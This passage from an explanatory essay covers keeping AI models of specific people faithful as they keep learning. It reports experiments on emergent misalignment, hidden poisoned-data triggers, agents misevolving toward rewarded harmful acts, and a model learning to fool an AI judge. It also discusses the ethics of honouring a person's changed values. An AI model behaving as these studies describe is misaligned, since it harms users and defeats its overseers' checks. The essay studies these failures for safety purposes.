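Byrnes also argues that if an AI system developed whole new sciences without human help, this open-ended learning would gradually displace the values it acquired by imitation. Byrnes thinks a prompt can't hold that much new understanding, so the system would have to keep changing its weights, and new material would eventually make up nearly all of its training. The system can't learn these sciences by imitation because people haven't written about them yet, so it needs another way to separate good ideas from bad ones, such as experimental results or a program that checks proofs. That test acts as an objective, and Byrnes expects that with enough training the system will pursue it ruthlessly and lose the decency it learned from human text.

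One reply is to include character training, which teaches a model to behave according to stated values, in every round. If it makes up a tenth of each round, it stays a tenth of the total, whereas character training done only at the start shrinks to a hundredth of the total once total training has grown a hundredfold. The same critic pointed out that people interpret new experiences through their existing values, which often strengthens those values.

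Byrnes replies that character training depends on patterns in human writing, where a promise to be honest usually comes before honest words. The further the weights move from those patterns, the less reason there is to expect the training to work. The developer could use a fixed AI judge instead, but with strong training the model would learn to fool the judge, and weak training would eventually fail to correct the model's drift. Nobody has built such a system, so experiments can't settle the question yet, but they can measure how much today's fine-tuning changes a model's character.

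The argument is much weaker against a model trained only to predict the biologist's next words. Training corrects its predictions toward what she actually wrote, so more training doesn't introduce a competing goal. The model also doesn't need to know how she revises her views, because it can learn the revised views from her next letter. It may still copy her badly or mistake a passing mood for a settled view, but training on her later letters can correct both errors.

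This protection weakens once the operator rewards anything else, such as drafts that she accepts quickly or that get the ministry to agree. Gwern's aim of higher-quality work and a hundredfold gain in productivity may require such a reward. The protection ends when she stops writing, and a model that keeps learning after that will need her update rule.

### The same letters, different lessons

Someone's past writing may not show how they would respond to new information. Suppose the biologist and a colleague both think there is a 30% chance that the cod stock is collapsing, and both advise against a closure in nearly the same words. A survey then finds few young fish. The biologist trusts such surveys, so she considers this result nine times as likely if the stock is collapsing as if it isn't. Her colleague thinks the survey boats miss a lot of fish, so he considers the result only one and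 a half times as likely if the stock is collapsing.

The biologist and her colleague both start with odds of 3 to 7. The biologist multiplies hers by 9, which gives 27 to 7, or a 79% chance of collapse. Her colleague's odds become 4.5 to 7, or 39%. If their earlier letters were the same, training on either set would produce the same model, and that model's estimate could match at most one of theirs after the survey.

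Real archives are more informative because they include reactions to earlier surveys. Fifteen years of these reactions might show how far the biologist trusts a survey, but they may give little evidence of how she would respond to the collapse of a fishing village if she had never seen one.

A model can predict a person's decisions accurately without capturing how they think. *DRAssist* (2025) describes an algorithm that correctly predicted 83% of individual votes on the US Supreme Court. It used the other eight justices' votes in the same case and voting patterns from earlier cases. It had no information about the subject of any case, so it didn't model how a justice responds to an argument.

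### A test with dated records

Testing a model on past years of the biologist's archive, one way to narrow disputes over drift and growth, takes four steps:

1. Train the model on the biologist's writing up to the end of 2020.
2. Ask it 100 yes-or-no questions and compare its answers with her views at that date.
3. Give it, in order, what she read and lived through from 2021 to 2025, including surveys, incoming letters and the loss of a grant, but nothing she wrote.
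4. Ask the questions again and compare the answers with her dated views from 2025.

Suppose the model matched her on all 100 questions in 2020, and she then changed her mind on 20.

| Model | Answers it changes | Changes she also made | Matches in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen in 2020 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Changes 20 answers at random | 20 | 4 | 68 |
| Follows some of her changes | 20 | 12 | 84 |
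| Follows all of them | 20 | 20 | 100 |

On yes-or-no questions, a learning model beats the frozen one only if more than half of its changes are ones she also made. Changing as often as she did isn't enough. The tester should also give the same events to a generic model, since she may have changed her mind in the way most people would. A harder test would use two people whose early writing was alike but who later disagreed, and check whether each model changed as its own person did.

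Some changes in a simulated person's answers will be noise. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that real people questioned twice, ten days apart, switched sides of a scale's midpoint in 8.1% of cases. On one underlying model, simulated people made by standard methods switched in 14.9–18.1% of cases, though nothing had happened to them between the two answers. On another model, most kinds of simulated people switched less often than real people. The tester should therefore repeat the questions several times before introducing any events.

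Hindsight is a more serious problem. A commercial model released in 2026 may have trained on the biologist's 2024 papers and on news of what happened to the cod, so the underlying model needs an early cutoff too. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) tested models with fixed cutoffs. They correctly answered 143 of 163 questions about presidents and major events from before their cutoffs, and none about later ones. Keeping later text out is difficult. Levine and colleagues' main model had some information about the Second World War despite its 1930 cutoff. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) adds that failing to recall later events proves little unless the model can recall earlier ones. If a model with a 1913 cutoff were free enough of later text, a researcher could use it to study an author who left dated letters from before and during the First World War.

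Studies of private messages, judges and survey panels have each used parts of this design. *Personalized Language Models for One-to-Many Private Communications* (2026) predicts a person's replies from earlier exchanges only, but models wording and style instead of opinions. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) predicts how US Supreme Court justices will answer a legal question from profiles based only on their earlier opinions. One version gives older opinions less weight. This can follow a trend in a justice's views but doesn't explain its cause. The study's basic prompt tells the model not to use information about the actual outcome, which is a weaker safeguard than an early cutoff.

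*Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held et al., 2026) covered a much longer period, using five waves of an American survey from 1986 to 2011 to predict the same people's answers in 2019. Accuracy on this task improved more slowly with model size than on most tasks that simulated opinions or behaviour. The models had no record of what happened to people between 2011 and 2019, so the study tested how well they could predict people's later answers from earlier ones and did not test how well they could learn from new events.

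*Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (Lin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the full test. Its simulated households start with beliefs and revise them when economic news becomes relevant to their circumstances. The same news can affect households differently. A stock-market crash, for example, mainly lowers confidence among those who own shares. In the ten months with the largest changes in American consumer confidence between 2014 and 2026, the simulation captured 46% of the movement, while the best statistical methods captured at most 8%.

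In a preregistered study, Lin and colleagues also surveyed 1,034 American adults three times between September and November 2026. They report that households mostly kept their views, that groups diverged, and that individuals revised theirs during prominent public events. But a few months of data on economic expectations can't show whether a model would change as one biologist does over five years of surveys, letters and lost grants.

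None of these studies trains a model on one person's writing, gives it that person's later experiences and compares its resulting opinions with the person's own. The biologist's operator could run this test now with her archive. If the model passed, that would support letting it learn from similar surveys while asking her fewer questions. If it did worse than the frozen version, the operator should stop it from revising its account of her opinions on its own and let it update only on what she writes.

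## Experiments on drift and its correction

Nearly all experiments on drift use assistants, the helpful characters that companies train chatbots to play, rather than models of real people. The results apply only partly to models of people. They can show how a kind of training or memory affects a network, and models of people run on the same kind of network. But the researchers treat a change from the original character as a fault, because an assistant isn't based on a real person who might have changed too.

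### Narrow training that changes character

A little training on one subject can change how a model behaves on many others. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The model learned to write flawed code, but it also began to give violent advice and to assert that AI should enslave humans. On selected questions unrelated to programming, 20% of its answers were of this kind, compared with none from the original model. The figure was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 after the same training. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

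The assistant's general bad behavior nearly disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for flawed code, for instance to teach a class. The code was the same, so the difference apparently came from what the answers implied about the character giving them. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, gave a possible reason in a 2026 podcast interview with Qureshi. He said that someone who secretly sabotages code but is otherwise kind and honest would be strange and rare in the text that models learn from, so it is easier for training to make the assistant bad in general.

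*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this account. It identifies a small set of directions in a network's activations that exist before fine-tuning and that four unrelated kinds of harmful training all use. Keeping those directions out of the activations during fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model without the harmful training produced misalignment rates of up to 45.4%. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats the cause as unsettled, because the competing explanations are based on different models and data.

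Researchers also disagree about how common the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both very large. Models usually learned the task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance. Betley and colleagues had doubted that stopping early would work, after following one mid-sized model through training. The 2026 study, which covered more models, probably deserves more weight here, but it is little help to an operator who updates a model every night, because continual learning has no final step.

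Suppose the biologist withholds a survey in a letter to a trawler owner because a journal has embargoed it, and her model is then trained on the letter. If the log doesn't mention the embargo, the model may learn to hide inconvenient results in general. Nobody has shown this for a model of a specific person, but the classroom result supports keeping her reasons in the log with her letters.

The experiment closest to a model of a real person also came from Evans's group. The researchers trained a model on 90 harmless details, such as tastes in soup and composers, that together fit Adolf Hitler. The model then identified itself as Hitler and expressed his politics, although the researchers had excluded politics from the training data. The method also worked with American presidents. A few details can therefore lead a model to imitate a whole person it already has information about. It has little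 information about an obscure biologist, so it would more likely fill the gaps with a stereotype, much as Peng and colleagues' models did. New letters about her garden might then shift its answers about fisheries.

### Rewards met in use

A model that learns on the job gets its rewards from that job. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay on LessWrong, compares this with how staff who bill by the hour can grow less honest about their time and how negotiators often get better at manipulation. Developers can screen training material before release, but they have much less control over what a deployed model learns from.

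Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, simulated a customer-service agent that stored its past exchanges and the ratings it received. They ran it for 100 rounds and tested it on ten requests every ten rounds. It behaved safely until round 60, when its safety collapsed. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund shortly before that and received a high rating, and from then on it associated refunds with success.

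In a larger test, the researchers wrote the memories themselves for 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance. Leading models of the time repeated whatever had earned good feedback, against the interests of the customer or the company, in more than 60% of cases with the memories and in none without them. For example, one medical agent reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing.

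The biologist's model receives a reward of this kind whenever a correspondent thanks it, if its memory records the thanks. One grateful reply might be enough to change the model. A test run every six months could miss the change for months, though someone might still be able to use a dated log to find the letter that caused it. Drift from weight changes can be slower. Shao and colleagues followed models that trained on coding problems the models had written themselves. Over 200 training steps, the models' responses to harmful requests became less safe, even though the problems contained nothing openly harmful.

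### Loss of earlier behaviour

Training on new material can also overwrite a model's old habits, even when the training rewards no bad behavior. MIT's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* describes SEAL, a method in which a model writes several sets of study notes on a new text and trains on the set that most improves its answers. Accuracy on questions rose by nearly 15%, but performance on earlier tasks slowly declined as the updates accumulated.

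Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) measures this trade-off by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the company's internal documents. The model's score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 43%, while its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 45%.

Training on familiar text can also cause drift. When Thinking Machines trained a larger model on its own replies, the model still became worse at following instructions. The company's tentative explanation is that each batch of replies differs slightly from the model's average behaviour, and these small errors add up. If this holds for person models, a model of the biologist that trains on its own letters could lose some of her manner, even if she would have signed every letter.

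### Long conversations

A conversation can change a model's character without changing its weights. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the average activations for each. The roles differed mainly in how much they resembled the default assistant. The researchers subtracted the average across the roles from the default assistant's average activations and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along this axis indicates how far the model has moved from its usual character.

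Other AI systems then played the users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, of up to 15 turns each. The models stayed near the assistant end when they helped with code or writing, but moved away from it when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about AI self-awareness. The latest user message explained 53–77% of the variation in a model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. A model's position therefore depended mostly on what it had just read rather than on how far it had already drifted, although earlier replies also influence what a user writes next.

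Requests for a particular author's voice also drew models away from the assistant character, and a person model always writes in a particular voice. *Persistent Personas?* found the opposite, with assigned characters slipping back towards the default. The two results could both be explained if current models don't stay in any character reliably. A person model may also be easier than an assistant to persuade to give harmful answers, since Lu and colleagues found more of them after a model had played a role far from the assistant. Playing a demon led to more harmful answers than playing an angel, though both roles were about equally far from the assistant.

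Models can drift quickly when they talk to each other. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a study that found significant drift within eight rounds when a model talked to a copy of itself. If the ministry also has a model write its letters, the correspondence will contain little human writing to keep the biologist's model in character.

### Memories the model wrote itself

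A conversation can affect later ones only if the system saves something from it, as most person models do. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent summarise strategies from its own work on ordinary software problems over three rounds. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this and 54.4% with the summaries in its prompt, although its weights hadn't changed.

An agent's behaviour can worsen over time for reasons other than memory. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran email agents on 1,867 messages from one mailbox at the American energy company Enron as it approached collapse. Faults such as leaking private information accumulated both with and without memory, because the emails were becoming more sensitive.

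To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers saved the agent's memory after every 200 messages and put the same 40 requests to each saved copy, without letting the agent store them. They counted an unsafe answer as a fault only if the agent had answered the same request safely without memory and they could trace the unsafe content to a stored item. The biologist's operator could use this design to test the effect of notes, just as comparing an updated model with a snapshot tests the effect of an update.

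In a simulated clinic and a simulated university office, fault rates rose as memory grew. They reached 30–50% for systems that searched their whole history broadly, but often stayed at 10–20% for a system that favoured recent messages. The researchers had chosen requests likely to cause trouble, so ordinary use would produce fewer faults. Most of the rise remained when they shuffled the messages, which suggests that the amount stored matters more than the order.

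Summaries also caused errors. In one example, two emails offered one employee £15,000 in severance pay and another £25,000. The system summarised these offers as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000, which neither email supported. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) argues, without an experiment, that repeated summarising can similarly change the recorded strength of a preference. For example, "would consider a closure if stocks were very low" might become "favours closures" after a few rounds.

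Even an accurate note can mislead a model if it applies the note too widely. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, gave eight models memories of a user's traits, such as thrift or impatience, then set them tasks where those traits were irrelevant. The memories led the models to choose worse tool settings 38–83% of the time, compared with 5–12% for neutral memories. Filtering the memories for relevance didn't fully solve the problem. This is worrying for a person model because it collects accurate notes about one person's traits. If the biologist's model has a note that she is careful with money, it might charter a survey boat with too little safety equipment.

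### Reflection and spread between models

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes two more routes to drift, for which there is less evidence. One is value systematisation, the AI researcher Richard Ngo's term for when an agent comes to treat its old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Utilitarians, for example, may start with ordinary moral intuitions and end up caring mainly about total welfare.

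Suppose the biologist's letters defend both fish stocks and fishing villages. When the two conflict, her model might decide that both matter only because they serve human welfare in the long run, save that conclusion, and apply it to every later letter. The essay lists conflicting goals as one trigger, along with unfamiliar situations and changes in basic beliefs. As an example of a changed belief, it cites Parfit, whose theory of identity led him to conclude that it is incoherent to care greatly about one's own future welfare and not at all about other people's.

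Researchers disagree about whether reflection would reorganise a model's values. People systematise their values too, so the biologist might have reached the same conclusion herself. Her past changes of mind would probably be weak evidence of whether she would have made so large a shift.

Values might also spread between models that share a memory or weight updates. If a company kept one shared memory for its models of a thousand scientists, a conclusion one model reached could end up in the biologist's letters. The essay cites Alex Mallen's argument that long-term, influence-seeking values are especially likely to spread because they give a model a motive to pass them on.

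Traits can also spread between models by accident. Evans's group taught a model to prefer owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too, although the researchers had removed any numbers associated with owls. The effect was strongest when both models came from the same base model. Models of different people will often share a base, so if the biologist's model trains on letters that her colleagues' models wrote, it may pick up some of their traits along with the content. A preference for owls is very different from scientific judgement, but this is another reason to train her model only on what she wrote.

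### Replay and lessons from an earlier version

Thinking Machines went on to repair the damage from training on its documents. It didn't have Qwen's original training data, so it began with a form of replay in which the original model answered a broad set of chat prompts and those answers were mixed in with the documents. Afterwards it added distillation, with the original model as the teacher and the retrained model as the student.

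| Training | Questions about the documents | Following instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18% | 85% |
| Documents only | 43% | 45% |
| 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same mixture, then distillation | 41% | 83% |

Replay preserved most of the old behaviour, but the model lost some new knowledge, and no mixture of old and new data preserved all of the old behaviour. Distillation restored nearly all of the behaviour that was still missing and also raised the score on the documents.

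During distillation, the retrained model writes its own replies to chat prompts, and the original model grades every token. Training reduces the average of

log p_new(token | text so far) − log p_old(token | text so far)

over the replies that the new model writes. Suppose the new model opens a reply with "No" with a probability of 0.6, where the old one would have done so with a probability of 0.2. That word adds log(0.6/0.2), or about 1.1, to the penalty. The average is zero when the two models always give the same probabilities. Like DAgger, which partly inspired it, the method corrects the learner in situations that the learner reaches itself. But the corrections come from a saved model, which can't have changed its mind.

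Replay preserves old responses, and distillation preserves the old model's responses, in both cases on prompts the operator picks. The operator can therefore preserve some of a person's traits and let others change. If the biologist now favours closures but is as courteous to students as ever, the operator can use the snapshot to teach her model courtesy with prompts about deadlines and references, and leave out any about cod. Replaying her whole archive would teach the model opinions she has given up. The separation worked well in the experiment, where following instructions had little to do with the contents of company documents. Her view of closures and her caution about weak data would be much harder to separate.

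A model can also seem repaired when it still misbehaves on some topics. Evans's group trained a model on recipes that were normal, except that those with fish or seafood also included something poisonous. The many harmless recipes kept the model's general behaviour good. It suggested freelancing when asked how to make money quickly, but stealing cargo from ships when asked how to do so in the maritime industry. Corrective training on good examples left similar triggers in place. A standard safety test might never mention the sea, and so miss a trigger that would appear in nearly every letter in a fisheries biologist's mail.

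### Limits on traits and memories

Operators can detect changes in a model's character from its internal activations by using persona vectors, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how to compute one. The builder collects the model's activations when it shows a trait, such as flattery, and when it doesn't, then subtracts the average of the second group from the average of the first. An operator can use the resulting vector to monitor how strongly the trait is present in new replies, or subtract a multiple of it from the activations to weaken the trait without retraining.

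Lu and colleagues' version, activation capping, intervenes only when a reply leaves the normal range:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

Here *h* stands for the activations at one layer, *v* for the Assistant Axis scaled to length one, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ for the position along that axis, and τ for the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and a reply's position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2*v* and moves the position up to 5. Capping 8 of one model's 64 layers and 16 of another's 80 cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that used role-play to trick the models, with no overall loss on four tests of ability.

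This cap would make a person model less accurate, because the biologist's letters would sound more like the assistant. A builder would need to compute an axis from her own writing and set the limits from the range found there. The new cap would then hold the model to her manner at the time of that writing, so if she had since become blunter, it would soften her new letters. Keeping persona directions out of the activations during fine-tuning could also prevent the model from learning a real change in her character.

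Using the vectors only for measurement avoids most of this trouble. If the readings show that the model has become blunter, the operator can ask the biologist whether she has too. A limit on flattery would also suit almost anyone, however much they had changed. But trait vectors are too coarse to detect some changes. The textbook describes a set of ten, one for each end of five standard personality dimensions, and none of them would detect a new opinion about quotas.

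Operators can also limit the influence of memories. Shao and colleagues instructed their coding agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision, which raised its refusal rate for harmful requests from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. This instruction holds the underlying model's judgement constant and discounts what it has learned since. That may be the wrong priority for a person model, because the note that the biologist has changed her mind is one of the memories it would discount.

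Al-Tawaha and colleagues instead built a monitor that checks the retrieved items before the agent replies. It caught 97–98% of the cases that would have led to a fault, but it also raised many false alarms. This kind of monitor better suits someone who has changed, because it looks for notes that don't belong in the current letter, whether they are old or new.

### Repeated character training

Character training uses a written statement of the assistant's values, called a constitution. *A list of research directions in character training* describes a recipe in which a stronger model with the constitution in its prompt acts as the teacher. The assistant then trains on its own answers to introspective questions about the constitution, and on ten-turn conversations about it between two copies of itself. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that developers could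 continue this training after deployment, and cites a protocol from Jackson and colleagues (2026) in which a model receives a small amount every day before it goes back into use. Byrnes doubts that character training could keep a system's values stable while it invented new sciences, but the biologist's model mostly has to resist drift caused by her mail.

Daily character training holds a document constant. For a person model, this could be the biologist's own statement of what she values and why. If her views change, a statement works better than a snapshot because she can read and edit it. If she doesn't update it, the daily training will keep teaching the model her old views. She may also be unable to write down much of what guides her, and the training won't protect whatever she leaves out from drift.

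The daily lessons also have to carry over to letters unlike the training examples. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) found that training can sometimes carry over to new situations. Training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the models' own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test raised the test score but did not improve results on separate audits.

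Seven months later, Lindsey wrote on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who showed that some kinds of training generalize, but whose direct training is an example of the failure Lindsey describes.

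Training on a few thousand lines of flawed code can affect a model's behavior far beyond coding, yet good training generalizes too little. Evans points out that almost any bad character counts as misaligned, while developers want one particular good character. A model of the biologist has an even narrower target, because it must match her and not just behave like a generally decent scientist. Kutasov and colleagues' results make it reasonable to train her model on why she supports a closure as well as on the fact that she does, so that it can apply her reasons when the ministry asks about herring. No experiment has yet shown that a model trained on one person's reasons will apply them to new questions.

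### Choosing the reference

Each of these remedies needs a reference, whether a set of old letters, a snapshot, a measured range or a written statement. Choosing the reference is fairly easy for an assistant, because the developer wants the original character back and counts a return to it as success.

Suppose the cod stock collapses in 2028, and both the biologist and her model become much harsher with the ministry. Distillation from the 2026 snapshot would make the model polite again. This would count as a successful repair in these experiments, even though it would make the model less like her. The experiments provide several ways to move a model towards a chosen version of a person, but no basis for choosing that version.

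## Whose values count when the person changes or dies

Before repairing a drifted model, an operator must choose which version of the person's values it should match: those she held earlier, those she holds now, those she will probably come to hold, or those she would endorse after careful reflection. The choice hardly matters unless her values change substantially, as they might if she lost her faith.

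Suppose a devout woman trains a model in 2026 to manage her giving. It reads appeals, checks charities' accounts and pays out $10,000 of her salary each year, nearly all of it to a mission run by her church. She also gives it a signed instruction to keep paying the mission if her faith ever weakens, whatever she says at the time. By 2032 she has stopped going to church, and she tells the model to send the money to a malaria clinic instead. She is of sound mind and nobody has pressured her. Assume for now that the model did not influence her change of mind.

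### The Russian nobleman

The best-known argument for siding with the earlier self comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise that she will refuse. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist, and that the man asking for her consent is only "his corrupted later self". In middle age, he asks her to let him revoke the document.

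Parfit thinks she could reasonably refuse, though most people believe that someone of sound mind can always release another person from a promise made to him. If a general orders an attack at dawn, tells his troops to disregard any later order, and then orders a retreat, they should retreat. A friend who promised a smoker never to give him cigarettes can refuse when the smoker later asks for one, but only because addiction impairs the smoker's judgement, and the nobleman's judgement isn't impaired. So his wife can think she is still bound only if she believes she made her promise to someone else, the young man she married. He no longer exists and can't release her, just as nobody could release her from a promise to a dead friend to help his children.

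On this reasoning, the donor's model should refuse her new instruction and keep paying the mission. But Parfit admits there are no fixed criteria for when a new self begins, and he bases the wife's conclusion partly on whom she loves. If the model treated the donor as a new person, it would be applying a threshold that somebody had set.

*Parfit and the Russians* (Beck, 1989) argues that Parfit's principle undermines the example. If a self can bind only itself, the young man had no right to give away land that only his later self would inherit. His wife has also changed over the years, so she may no longer be bound by her younger self's promise. And the husband still has many of the young man's memories and character traits, which should give him some right to release her.

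The point about the wife doesn't apply to a frozen model, because the model doesn't change, but the point about the land still does. If the donor of 2026 and the donor of 2032 are the same person, she can change her mind. If they are different people, the earlier donor had no right to spend the later donor's salary. Either way, the model should send the 2032 money to the clinic.

Money that she put irrevocably into a trust for the mission in 2026 is different, because it was hers to give and she has already given it. She may also owe something to the mission if it hired a teacher after she pledged five years' support. But the mission could release her from that obligation, which would exist even if her younger self's wishes carried no weight.

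### A lapse or a change of mind

The argument for following the donor's present wishes is weaker if she still believes in the mission and just wants the money for a holiday. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025) discusses this difficulty for AI advisers that help people live by their own values. An adviser that preserves the values its user started with ("dropping anchor") may miss a real change, while one that accepts whatever the user now says ("chasing the horizon") may encourage every lapse.

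When a user rejects the model's picture of her, Lang considers three explanations: the model was wrong from the start, the user's values have changed, or she is denying values she still holds because living up to them is hard. What she says can help distinguish them. "I never cared about the mission" suggests a faulty model, while "I no longer believe" suggests a change. If she feels she is betraying herself, that would be some evidence that she still holds the old values, whereas feeling that the old commitment belongs to someone else would be evidence against it. But Lang concedes that a change of values and an excuse can sound almost the same.

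Lang's solution is for the model to reason with the user. It would ask what she believed before and what led her to change. If the change was sudden, large and poorly motivated, it would require a better explanation before revising its picture of her.

This is reasonable for an adviser, because the worst an adviser with an outdated picture of the donor can do is give her bad advice. But her model controls payments. If it waited for a convincing explanation, it would withhold her own money until she argued well enough, and people often can't explain why they stopped believing in God. The model could ask its questions and then pay the clinic. If she worries about lapses, she could arrange in advance for large changes to take effect after a week. This would give her time to reverse a decision made on a bad evening, without letting her younger self block the change permanently.

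### Margo's happy life and her earlier wishes

Dementia makes the conflict harder, because the person may no longer be able to reconsider what she decided earlier. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Dworkin (1986) argues that we respect choices we think unwise because autonomy lets each of us shape a life around our own character and convictions. People's knowledge of their own interests can't be the only reason, since we also let people smoke who would rather not. For Dworkin, shaping a whole life includes deciding how others will treat us after we can no longer shape it ourselves. One of his examples is a document that someone might well sign, directing that her property go to charity instead of paying for her care.

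Dworkin tests this idea, which he calls precedent autonomy, on a Jehovah's Witness who has formally refused blood transfusions but pleads for one when he needs it to survive. If he is competent, doctors should give him the blood, because his plea is a new exercise of autonomy. If he has become deranged, giving him the blood would violate his autonomy, because he no longer has the capacity to overrule his earlier decision.

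Dworkin's view therefore supports the donor's last competent decision over her 2026 instruction, since she changed her mind while she was still in charge of her life. If she develops severe dementia in 2035, starts singing hymns again, and asks the model to pay the mission, Dworkin's view implies that the model should keep paying the clinic.

A model trained on her devout letters could make this view easy to misapply. Dworkin suggests that choices "radically discontinuous" with someone's previous values may be a sign that the person has lost the necessary capacity. Her family might then treat her loss of faith in 2032 as an early symptom, and the model might appear to support them because it would have predicted that she would stay devout. Someone should assess her competence by a test other than whether she agrees with her old self.

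In his 1993 book *Life's Dominion*, Dworkin discussed Margo, a real Alzheimer's patient whom the medical student Andrew Firlik had described. She liked painting, peanut butter and jelly sandwiches, and mystery novels, though she seemed to lose her place in the novels. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin imagined that years earlier she had signed a document refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. He argued that doctors should honour the document and let her die.

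Dworkin argued for following Margo's earlier wishes on the basis of her interests as well as her autonomy. As Bae explains in *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives*, Dworkin distinguishes experiential interests, which matter for the pleasure they bring, from critical interests, which make a life better or worse as a whole. Golf is an experiential interest, so someone who doesn't enjoy it isn't making a mistake by not playing. Critical interests include what a person considers most important, and Dworkin thought that failing in these makes her life worse even if she never notices. He generally ranks critical interests higher, so Margo's earlier view of how her life should end outweighs her present pleasures.

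In *Dworkin on Dementia*, Dresser (1995) replied that doctors should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. She doubted that most people care about the shape of their whole lives as much as Dworkin supposed, since many take each day as it comes. People who sign such directives may have little idea of what dementia will be like for them, and nobody has to inform them before they sign, as a doctor must inform a patient before an operation.

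Jaworska, in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, disputes the claim that patients like Margo can no longer form critical interests. *Advance decisions in dementia* argues that they keep some right to have their present choices respected, because this gives them a sense of liberty.

If Margo had a person model, under Dworkin's view it should find the document she signed, confirm that she never withdrew it while competent, and give it to her doctors. The doctors should look first at how Margo lives now under Dresser's view. A model trained on what she wrote before her illness has very little information about this, so it should defer to the people who see her every day.

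Suppose the donor's $10,000 for the clinic would otherwise pay for weekly music sessions that she loves. Dworkin's view would favour the clinic, and Dresser's reasoning would favour the music. Dresser's seems more persuasive here, because the donor would feel the loss of the sessions and probably didn't anticipate it. If she had enough money for both, there would be little reason to override the last decision she made while competent.

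### Weighing past, present and future selves

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew's 2019 book *Choosing for Changing Selves* offers an alternative to letting one self win. It treats a person's past, present and future selves somewhat like members of a group that has to make a decision together. Each self rates the options, and the person chooses the one with the highest weighted average:

*V*(*a*) = *w*₁*u*₁(*a*) + *w*₂*u*₂(*a*) + *w*₃*u*₃(*a*)

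Here *u*₁, *u*₂ and *u*₃ are the values that the past, present and future selves place on option *a*, and the weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ add up to 1. If the donor isn't sure what she will value later, she can average over the possibilities.

Suppose that in 2026 the donor is devout and rates the mission at 10 and the clinic at 4. In 2032 she rates them at 5 and 6. The model predicts that by 2040 she will rate them at 1 and 8.

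| Weights (past, present, future) | Mission | Clinic | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 6.7 | 5.4 | Mission |
| One third each | 5.3 | 6.0 | Clinic |
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 | 3.9 | 6.6 | Clinic |

All three rows use the same ratings, so the decision changes only because the weights change. If the present self's weight stays at 0.3, the mission wins whenever the past self's weight is above 0.4.

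The ratings also need a common scale. The devout donor might have believed that people's souls depended on the mission and rated it 40 points above the clinic instead of six. The mission would then win even with the weights in the last row. Without some limit on the scale, the most fervent self will usually decide the outcome. Pettigrew recognises that comparing the strength of different selves' values is a problem, as comparing different people's satisfactions is in economics.

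Someone has to decide how much weight each of a person's selves gets. Pettigrew allows people considerable freedom in setting these weights, and one natural approach gives more weight to selves who are more closely connected to the present one. But if the donor sets the weights in 2032, her values at that time indirectly decide how much her earlier values count. If she fixed them in 2026, she would be binding her later self, much as the nobleman does. If the developer supplies a default, few users will notice that it decides whether their old convictions still count.

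A builder can also set the weights by accident. Suppose the archive contains 2,000 letters from the donor's devout years and 150 from the years since. If the builder trains on all of them equally, about 93% of the training examples will come from the devout years. The model may well answer as if the donor's earlier values had most of the weight, although the 93% isn't itself a weight in Pettigrew's formula.

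Predicted values would be a poor standard on their own. If the model had predicted in 2026 that she would lose her faith, that wouldn't have justified ending her payments to the mission while she still believed in it. Predicting what someone will value doesn't make the later values better. The nobleman expected his ideals to fade and regarded this as corruption.

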